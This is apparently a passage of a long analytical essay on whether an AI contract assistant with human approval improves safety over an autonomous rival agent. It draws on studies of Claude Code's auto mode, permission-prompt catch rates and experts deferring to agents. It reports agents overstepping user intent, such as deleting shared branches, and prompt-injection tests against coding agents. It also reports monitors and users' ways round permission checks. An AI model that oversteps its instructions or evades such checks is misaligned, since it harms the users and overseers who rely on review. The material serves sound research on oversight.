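| Revenue added by entry | $0 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Fewer mistakes per thousand contracts than the agent | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Mistakes avoided a year at firms that would have used the agent | 54 | 300 | 120 |

With these numbers, the company prevents the most mistakes among the rival's would-be customers when the two products are moderately different. If the products are nearly alike, the company takes all its business from the rival but changes very little for those customers. If the products are very different, it makes a large difference to the customers it takes from the rival, but they are few, and most of its sales are new.

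The best evidence on replacement comes from AI models, not applications. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and compared use in the 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other companies' models lost little. But when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model, it won a very large share within a week, and use of the other leading models stayed on trend. So the clearest case of replacement was between two versions of the same product, as we would expect if similar products share customers.

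This comparison assumes that a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere, a weakness that Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, pointed out in an earlier analysis. Grok Code Fast 1 was free in one popular coding application, which could easily have drawn people in, so some of the apparently new use may have replaced use that OpenRouter doesn't record. Developers can also change models far more easily than a law firm can change its contract software.

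In legal software, the leading products look more like the first column of the table. LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) reports that the two rivals launched their products a day apart, and that people have long accused them of copying each other. Move the Needle describes Legora's agent as working through an assignment and preparing a first result for a lawyer to review. If Legora is the rival, it would probably serve many of the same law firms, but premise 2 is in doubt because its product has a review step too.

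The two premises are most compatible when buyers care little about the difference in design. A law firm may choose its software because it is cheap or works well inside Microsoft Word, and keep the default approval settings. The assistant and the agent could then have very different defaults and still compete for the same customers. The other parties to the contracts might care a great deal, but they don't choose the software.

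### What reaches the model's developer

Even if law firms spend the same total with or without the company, the developer's income can change, for example through price competition. Suppose the products are nearly alike, and 90 firms would have paid $100,000 each for the agent. The company's entry pushes the price of both products down to $90,000, and ten more firms buy. Customers still spend $9 million, but if each firm's contracts require $30,000 of model use, the developer now receives $3 million instead of $2.7 million. Application developers do generally pay by use. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge them a fixed price per token with no volume discounts.

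The available measurements suggest that this mechanism is weak in the short run. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model, and estimated that a 1% lower price brings a seller about 1.1% more use. Much of that increase comes from competing sellers, so the effect on total use must be substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds little to price, although hobbyists are very sensitive to it. But these findings are about prices for models, and a price cut on a finished product could matter more to a small law firm that can't build its own. Demirer and colleagues also note that firms may take a long time to respond.

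Autonomous products may also use the model more for each dollar a customer pays. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agents fixing real software problems used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. Most were input tokens, because an agent feeds the growing record of its work back into the model at every step. But the tasks differed, and fixing a problem is worth more to a customer than chatting about one. The ratio for two products that review the same contract would surely be much smaller.

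GitHub's coding product, Copilot, gives more direct evidence about what a customer's dollar buys. In announcing a billing change, GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and an autonomous session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount, and that it had absorbed much of the extra cost. Since June 2026 it has charged for most use by the token. A heavy user of agents now has to pay more once the monthly allowance runs out, rather than getting more model use for the same money.

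Contract agents may also pass on a larger share of their revenue, but this is only a plausible guess. If they do, it helps the cautious company. In the example with 100 law firms, if the assistant still pays the developer 30% of its revenue but the agent pays 45%, entry raises the developer's income by $150,000 instead of $600,000, because 30 firms moved to a product that uses the model less. If the agent pays 50%, the developer gains nothing, even though the law firms spend $2 million more. A 50% share would be high, since ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), an investor's survey, projects average gross margins of 53% on AI products in 2026, which leaves 47% for all the costs of delivering the product.

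The choice of model also affects a frontier developer's income. Demirer and colleagues found that legal users on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens in late 2025, while those in search-engine marketing paid $1.40. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. If the assistant ran on a cheap open model and the agent on a frontier model, every customer who chose the assistant over the agent would reduce the frontier developer's income.

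An entrant might also push its rival to release sooner. Suppose the company's announcement of the assistant causes the agent to come out six months early, and 40 law firms buy the agent straight away. In those six months, those firms send out 20,000 contracts that no lawyer has to read. The assistant keeps 30,000 contracts a year from going out that way, so it takes eight months to offset the earlier release. The developer also receives $600,000 from the agent's early sales.

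Again, this is a mechanism, not a measured effect. Ambrogi reported that Microsoft was the fourth AI giant to enter legal software in five months, but all four may have been responding to better models. The launches by Harvey and Legora are even weaker evidence, because a product takes longer than a day to build. Both companies must already have been working on theirs, though one may have moved its announcement forward. A rival may also decide to wait and learn from the first company's prices and mistakes.

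### When entry adds nothing

The claim that a company adds nothing to total revenue is true only under narrow conditions. Every customer must be someone who would otherwise have bought the rival's product and spent the same amount on it. The company's entry must not change total spending by changing prices, or change when the rival releases its product. For the developer's income to stay the same, the two products must also use the same amount of its models per customer, and lower prices must not increase use.

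Differences can also cancel out, as they do when the developer receives 50% of the agent's revenue and 30% of the assistant's. A founder would need to know a rival's costs very well to count on that.

The design argument does not require the effect on AI revenue to be exactly zero. In the main example, with both companies paying 30%, entry gives the developer an extra $600,000 a year, and lawyers review 30,000 contracts that would otherwise have needed no review. Someone who worries about AI revenue could reasonably accept that trade if the lawyers catch enough mistakes.

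## What human review in a product consists of and what it catches

How many mistakes the lawyers catch depends partly on what the software gives them to review. Premise 2 is that the rival's product would have less human review, but "less" could mean that it requires approval less often or that it requires approval for less important things. Premise 3 is that the company's own review is effective, which may depend on how that review is set up.

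### What a person checks, and when

Two products can differ in who starts the work. A lawyer who uploads a contract to the assistant at least knows the contract exists and has decided that software should handle it. The agent can receive a contract, edit it and send it out before anyone at the firm knows about it.

Products can also differ in what the person reviews. She might approve a plan ("lower the liability cap, lengthen the notice period, leave the rest alone"), each action just before the AI takes it, or the finished redline. A plan is quick to read, and rejecting it wastes little work because the AI hasn't started the edits, but reviewing it can't catch mistakes the AI makes later.

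Defaults matter most when nobody is paying attention. If the lawyer is on holiday, the agent sends the contract without her review, while the assistant holds it until she returns.

A product can also choose which actions to send for human review by whether a person could undo them. A lawyer can reverse an edit to a draft, but an offer of unlimited liability is hard to take back once the other side has read it. Most of what agents do is easier to reverse than that. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, which reports on a study by Anthropic, puts the share of irreversible actions at 0.8% and gives an email to a customer as the example. A product could ask a person about those eight actions in a thousand and let the rest go ahead. This works only if the software can tell which actions are irreversible, and if someone notices in time when a reversible one goes wrong.

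Most measurements of review come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It can ask permission before it acts or run in auto mode, the default for many subscribers since August 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reads the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

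| | Contract assistant | Contract agent | Claude Code with permission prompts | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | A lawyer uploads a contract | A contract arrives | A programmer describes a task | A programmer describes a task |
| What a person must approve | Every proposed change | Nothing | Commands and file edits, unless she has allowed them in advance | Very little, unless the classifier keeps blocking the agent |
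| What is hard to undo | Nothing until the contract goes out | The sent contract | Some commands, such as deleting shared data | The same commands |

### Reviewing the steps or the result

In 2022 Ought, the non-profit research group that created Elicit, distinguished between supervising an AI's process and supervising its outcomes. To supervise outcomes in contract review, a reviewer would judge the finished contract, or wait to see whether it led to a dispute, and correct the AI accordingly. To supervise the process, the reviewer would check which clause the AI read, which of the firm's standard terms it compared it with, and why it concluded that the liability cap was too high.

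Ought argued for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check. People often can't judge a result in time. A flaw in a contract may surface only years later in court, and a long-range forecast is no easier to judge. An AI trained only on results may also learn to produce whatever its judges like.

Ought was mainly thinking about how developers build and train AI, but the distinction also applies to what a product shows its users. A programmer who approves a command at a permission prompt has approved only one step and may have no idea what it is for, although the prompt can look like supervision of process because it comes in the middle of the work.

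If the lawyer sees more of the AI's reasoning, she might notice a false assumption, or she might be persuaded by a bad argument. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about an early version of the classifier, Anthropic explains that it hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it toward a bad decision. When engineers put the explanations and the results of earlier actions back in, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

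### A scale of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role left to the user:

1. **Operator.** The user directs the work and calls on the AI for help.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for advice and preferences along the way.
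4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs her to sign off on something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They treat this as a choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. So the company and its rival could build on the same frontier model and still make products with different levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify agents, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which would not capture that difference.

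The rival's agent is at level 5 if a law firm can only read its logs and switch it off. The assistant is harder to place. Its lawyer is an approver, which suggests level 4, but she approves every change rather than an occasional important one, and an agent at level 1 also waits for the user's approval when it suggests an action. The scale describes her role but doesn't measure how closely she reviews each change. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. They also point out that if an agent at level 4 needs only a simple approval to do what an agent at level 5 does alone, the two carry similar risks.

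They also propose a test in which an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with a person who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work. A founder who wants to test premise 3 also needs to know how much harm the helper would stop, which this test doesn't measure.

People are leaving agents alone for longer. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, which Darwin reports on, found that the longest stretches of work before the agent stopped had nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro, a self-driving company, now leaves research agents running overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. Anthropic also found, in a separate analysis of about 400,000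 sessions, that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

A programmer who has turned off the approval prompts may still be watching, so counting approval screens alone would miss this kind of review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites the February study's finding that experienced users let actions through automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In the paper's own survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 57% said they watch the output and step in when needed.

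### What an approval rate can't tell us

The catch rate, *c*, is the fraction of harmful actions proposed by the AI that a person or a program stops before they take effect:

*c* = harmful actions stopped / harmful actions proposed.

If the AI proposes 30 harmful actions and a reviewer stops 12, then *c*, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, is 0.4, and 18 get through. Calculating *c* requires knowing which actions were harmful, and nobody records that in everyday use. Companies do know how often users click "approve", but they can't calculate *c* from that alone.

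Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A programmer who rejects 30 of every 1,000 approves 97%, whether her rejections include all 5 dangerous commands (a catch rate of 1) or none of them (a catch rate of 0).

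Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for single actions. This is fairly good evidence that people read the plans, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a harm. A programmer may prefer another method or realise that she asked for the wrong thing. When Wu and colleagues asked people why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

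The harmful step may also be missing from the plan. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. She could have read "delete old branches" in a plan and seen nothing wrong. Experienced developers still tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

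The catch rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who blocks everything scores a perfect 1. It needs to be read alongside the share of harmless actions blocked. Anthropic measured both for the early version of its classifier. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and caught about 93% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the first had blocked, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but lowered the catch rate to 83%. With only 52 cases, both catch rates are rough estimates.

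### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure a catch rate directly, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to join what they knew only as a coding study. The testers approved or rejected Claude Code's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

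The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the disagreements, from which we can work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 17 if they had been as good at spotting those as they were at spotting the rest, so some of the same commands seem to have been hard for both checks to catch. In a real product with both, people might look more carefully because they see fewer prompts, or less carefully because they know the software has already screened the commands.

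Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop is a difference between people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start.

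Anthropic published these results while announcing and defending a change to its own product. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. A programmer working on her own company's systems might do much better than 13.6%. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably have been harder to notice.

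The result applies to typical approval and may not hold for careful approval. In its earlier post, Anthropic said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Even in the announcement, Anthropic recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (those customers rely on).

Auto mode could also lead people to use the agent more, which would give it more chances to do damage. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with the testers. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). That is a much smaller increase, but people who trust auto mode may also give the agent more dangerous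 work.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied ordinary use during May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and had an AI model grade the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because deleting a database on the user's orders isn't a failure of the review.

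Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These are real harms on people's own projects, which the experiment couldn't provide. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the risk across all sessions depends on how many Anthropic's systems flagged. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Manual approval would then have slightly fewer harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 of each, auto mode would have far fewer, with 24 compared to 63.

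The users also chose their own mode, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. A programmer about to change a production database has good reason to keep the prompts on, and more can go wrong in her session than in one where somebody is building a game.

"Manual" review can also cover less than the name suggests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, engineers were so tired of prompts that they were moving towards bypassing the checks, and the company adopted auto mode to stop this. So a product with a very strict default can end up with less review than one with a looser default that people keep.

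### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Programmers who use agents need to check both the code the agent writes and the actions it takes while writing it, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both kinds of checking.

Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said so, a difference small enough to be chance. Of all respondents, 21% often approved without close review when the action was reading passwords and other sensitive files, compared with 36% when it was using the internet or connected tools.

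People who knew about the dangers were no more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to explain it. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported reviewing less carefully than the rest before approving six of the seven types of action.

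People who inspected diffs, which mark exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without much scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

The survey answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample isn't representative. Still, the survey weakens one possible objection to the experiment with planted commands, which is that the testers were careless only because the code wasn't theirs. If that were true, we would expect programmers to report much closer attention in their own work.

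Human review may work better for the contract assistant than for a coding agent. A redline is a kind of diff, and the lawyer reads the finished work, which is the part programmers say they check carefully. But half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A lawyer with forty changes to review and a client on the phone could easily approve edits for the same reason.

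The survey also found that the autonomy people gave their agents depended much more on the person than on the task. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%, and the rest was unexplained. So the founder can expect the same approval screen to get careful review at one law firm and very little at another.

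### When the reviewer already agrees

A reviewer could in principle recognise a dangerous command because it is wrong, but many decisions in a contract have no single right answer. For example, a lawyer could reasonably ask for a liability cap of one year's fees or two, and her client relies on her judgment to choose between them.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines the assumption that experts still make the judgment calls when an agent does the work. It summarises an experiment by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each specialist used Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme for farms was working, then recommended whether to extend or end it. The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options.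 The specialists didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured.

Specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

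The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Its assigned view moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, also points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were defensible, so going along with the agent wasn't a mistake. The researchers had told the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

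The specialists also did better work with the agent than without it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A client would probably prefer the analysis done with the agent, but she shouldn't count the specialist's signature as an independent second opinion.

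Even experts may do worse when they use an automated tool. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated detection tool.

When a lawyer reviews the assistant's proposed changes to a contract, the list already reflects the AI's judgment about which clauses matter. She can reject a bad change, but the list won't show her a clause that the AI should have changed and didn't. One remedy is to ask her, before she sees any suggestions, which terms she would insist on. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers recommend something similar, in which an agent could ask for the user's view first or give the best case for both options. Asking the lawyer first takes her a few minutes per contract and may be more useful than another approval button at the end.

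### Where to put the review

In the running example, the agent lets through 30 serious mistakes per thousand contracts and the assistant lets through 20. If the AI in both products makes the same 30 mistakes, the lawyers using the assistant catch a third of them. The next table shows how many mistakes would remain at other catch rates. The rates for the testers come from Anthropic's experiment, and the 50% for an automated contract check is invented.

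| Check before the contract goes out | Catch rate | Mistakes remaining per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30 |
| A lawyer who catches as much as testers did after 50 prompts | 5% | 28.5 |
| A lawyer who catches as much as the average tester | 13.6% | 25.9 |
| The lawyer in the running example | 33% | 20 |
| An automated check and no lawyer | 50% | 15 |

A mistake in a contract differs greatly from a dangerous command, so there is no reason to expect lawyers to catch exactly the same share as the testers did. If they did, the company would prevent about four mistakes per thousand contracts rather than ten. If the rival also added an automated check that caught half the mistakes, the agent would be safer than the assistant, even though no lawyer read the contracts.

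The company could respond by asking its lawyers to review less. Suppose a lawyer has 20 minutes for a contract with 40 proposed changes, which gives her 30 seconds for each, and at that speed she catches 15% of the mistakes. The company redesigns the assistant so that it picks out the five most doubtful changes for her and makes the other 35 itself. She now has four minutes for each and catches 60% of the mistakes she sees. The sorting isn't perfect, and only 70% of the mistakes are among those five changes. The catch rate for the whole contract is then

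0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

With an eighth as many approvals, the product stops nearly three times as many mistakes. If the sorting showed her only 20% of the mistakes, she would catch only 12% of all mistakes, fewer than if she skimmed all forty changes. The company could test the sorting by adding a few randomly chosen changes from the rest to the ones she reviews.

Auto mode relies on human review in roughly this way. Claude Code allows edits inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. Respondents to the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted similar safeguards. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 59% mentioned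 limits on what an agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions.

The lawyer's ability to catch mistakes may also change over the years, even if the screen stays the same. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. A junior lawyer who has never drafted a liability clause will probably be a poor judge of the five hardest changes in a contract. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, protecting people's skills, and adding deliberate friction at important moments. These remedies need testing in products like the assistant.

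More human review does not always make a design safer. An extra approval screen can tire the lawyer and make her worse at reviewing the screens that matter. If the rival's agent held only contracts with a changed liability cap for a lawyer to review and sent out the rest on its own, it would have far less human review than the assistant but might let fewer serious mistakes through.

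## Whether a design with more human review survives competition

Suppose the founder designs the review well, and for every thousand contracts, lawyers using the assistant catch ten mistakes that the agent would have sent out. Premise 4 is that this advantage lasts long enough to matter. Among the 30 law firms that would otherwise have bought the agent, the assistant prevents 300 mistakes a year. That comes to 150 mistakes if the advantage lasts six months and 1,500 if it lasts five years.

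### The case that agents win

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Writing for the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that nobody really gets to choose between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them. Their argument has four steps:

1. People make inventions soon after they become possible. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day.
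2. A society can give up a technology only if it has a good substitute. Countries can do without nuclear power because they have coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which nothing else could replace.
3. AI that does a whole job has no good substitute. Someone who cleans with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.
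4. Companies will therefore build such AI whatever any one of them decides. A company that refuses only leaves the work to others.

Gwern Branwen made an earlier form of this case in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argued that AI systems that only give advice would lose out to ones that act.

The limit in step 3 applies to review as well as to cleaning. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes on each contract needs 333 hours to review 1,000 of them. If cheaper drafting leads the firm to handle 10,000 contracts, the same review takes 3,333 hours, which is nearly a year of full-time work for two lawyers. The firm will then be tempted to send some contracts out unread.

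But Barnett and colleagues are writing about the long run. They expect AI to assist people for as long as its abilities are limited, and they accept that regulation can delay a technology. Premise 4 requires only a few years' delay. Also, an agent that does nearly the whole job could still stop for a lawyer's signature, so even if Mechanize's kind of product fully succeeded, that wouldn't determine how much human review it has.

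In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that people have steered technology before and can do it again. He has a business interest in the answer because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI that works only for its individual user. Mechanize also has a business interest in the answer, and its essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

Two of Drago's examples bear on product design. The Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but didn't build carts, so the same invention led to different products in different places. Renewable energy is closer to the contract case. A customer gets the same electricity from a solar panel as from a coal plant, and the cleaner design became competitive because governments and investors paid for it while it was still too expensive to compete.

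Drago's other examples are mostly about timing. The Apollo programme put people on the moon long before ordinary economic incentives would have, and Drago argues that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT sped up the whole AI industry. These cases suggest that a determined group can bring an invention forward, but they give little reason to think a founder could keep a review step in a product that already exists. Roman concrete, another of his examples, is if anything a warning that an excellent design can disappear, since people forgot how to make it for nearly two thousand years.

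The solar comparison also has a weak point. Panels got cheaper as factories made more of them, and Drago hopes AI that assists people will follow a similar learning curve. Software that picks out the doubtful clauses may well improve with use, but the lawyer's 20 minutes will cost about the same however many firms buy the assistant.

One of Drago's two further reasons for hope is that talent is scarce, so a few gifted people who refuse to work on automation can slow it down. He mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. His argument is plausible for frontier research, but a rival can build a contract agent with ordinary engineers and someone else's model.

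Drago also describes what he calls a countermarket, in which people whose jobs are under threat will pay for tools that keep them competitive. Lawyers fit this well because they often choose their own software. But a partner who buys the agent may be glad to need fewer junior lawyers. Drago concedes that AI that assists people may not stay competitive at every task, and he thinks its makers must act while ordinary people still have money to spend.

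### How Claude Code lost its prompts

Claude Code shows how a review step can disappear under pressure from users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, in which the agent asked before every file write and every command, as purposefully conservative. Anthropic says users were approving 93% of prompts when it added auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview, at first only for Team customers.

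In May Anthropic extended the option to the Pro plan, and in June Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In July Anthropic renamed "default" mode, in which a person approves actions, to "Manual". Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*.

Manual approval therefore remained the default for less than five months after an automated alternative became available. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations.

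Many users had stopped relying on permission prompts before Anthropic did. A quarter of sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session that way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Business users of auto mode made 25% more code changes, though this may overstate auto mode's effect, since the busiest programmers had the most reason to adopt it. A manager choosing between two coding agents would still notice the figure.

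Anthropic had its own reason to want fewer interruptions. It was selling models that could work for hours on a large task, and a model that stops every few minutes for permission is hard to leave running. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens the classifier uses, so they had one less reason to stay with manual approval.

The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that the prompts that disappeared had been catching very little. Claude Code's history is therefore good evidence that nominal review doesn't last, but much weaker evidence about whether effective review would.

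OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, went through the first part of the same sequence. Until April 2026, users could either approve each action that left the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent works freely, or switch the restrictions off. OpenAI then added a third option, in which a second AI agent decides whether an action may leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

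In one illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need permission. The reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route after four of the refusals and stops to ask a person after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

Trębacz and colleagues report the same pressures that Anthropic did. Some users gave Codex full access, and a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command that begins with "python". Most Codex desktop use inside OpenAI, measured in tokens, soon ran under Auto-review. In August users still had to select it, and *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a new command-line option for doing so. The two products came to share a design within about a month. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the same complaints.

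Anthropic and OpenAI still competed on how well their automated checks worked. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model under Auto-review. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so much of the gap came from the models rather than the checks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review since the test. Even with these caveats, a safety feature has a better chance in the market when its seller can measure how well it works.

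People kept reading the finished code themselves for longer. Then, on 23 November, Anthropic announced a product in *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) that can approve routine code changes if a team's written policy allows it. Anthropic acknowledges that most teams want a person to approve every change. It says teams could easily keep up with this when people wrote every line, but Claude now writes most of the code on the Claude Code team.

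On that team, where Claude's review is one check among several, the number of changes merged more than doubled between June and September, and the share later reversed fell by more than 40%. The total number of reversed changes could still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

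### Whether buyers will pay for a human hand

A company could try to keep its human review step by charging more for it, but this works only if buyers value having a person involved. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, looked for this preference in three studies with 1,025 participants.

Some participants improved a plain computer game resembling Pong or Tetris by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, testing the result after each round. For other games, an AI wrote a single instruction and could not test the result. Buyers then said how much they would pay, out of their own bonus, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the plain one.

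In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Games by professionals from creative industries did better than those by amateurs, but worse than the AI's. Telling buyers who had designed a game made almost no difference. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.79).

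This finding weakens the case for selling the assistant on its human involvement. It is weaker evidence about review, because Conlon and Schwardmann tested who should design a product, and nobody in the experiment checked for mistakes. A player knows within a minute whether a game is fun, and a bad one costs a few cents. A law firm may not discover a flawed clause for years, and the flaw may be very expensive. The firm might not care who drafted the clause and still pay a lawyer to check it, much as it pays for insurance.

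The designers' confidence may carry over better to lawyers. Amateurs expected their games to beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals expected theirs to win by 17 cents. If lawyers overrate their own edits in the same way, that mistake could keep human review in use for a while.

### What rivals do in response

Whether the design survives depends on rival sellers as well as buyers. Forethought warns that if someone speeds up an application's development for its benefits, the market may invest less in it, and the application may return to its old path once that person stops. Automation may also make the work trivially easy to repeat later. If the company spends two years developing a screen that explains each edit, a rival might have an AI build a similar one in a week.

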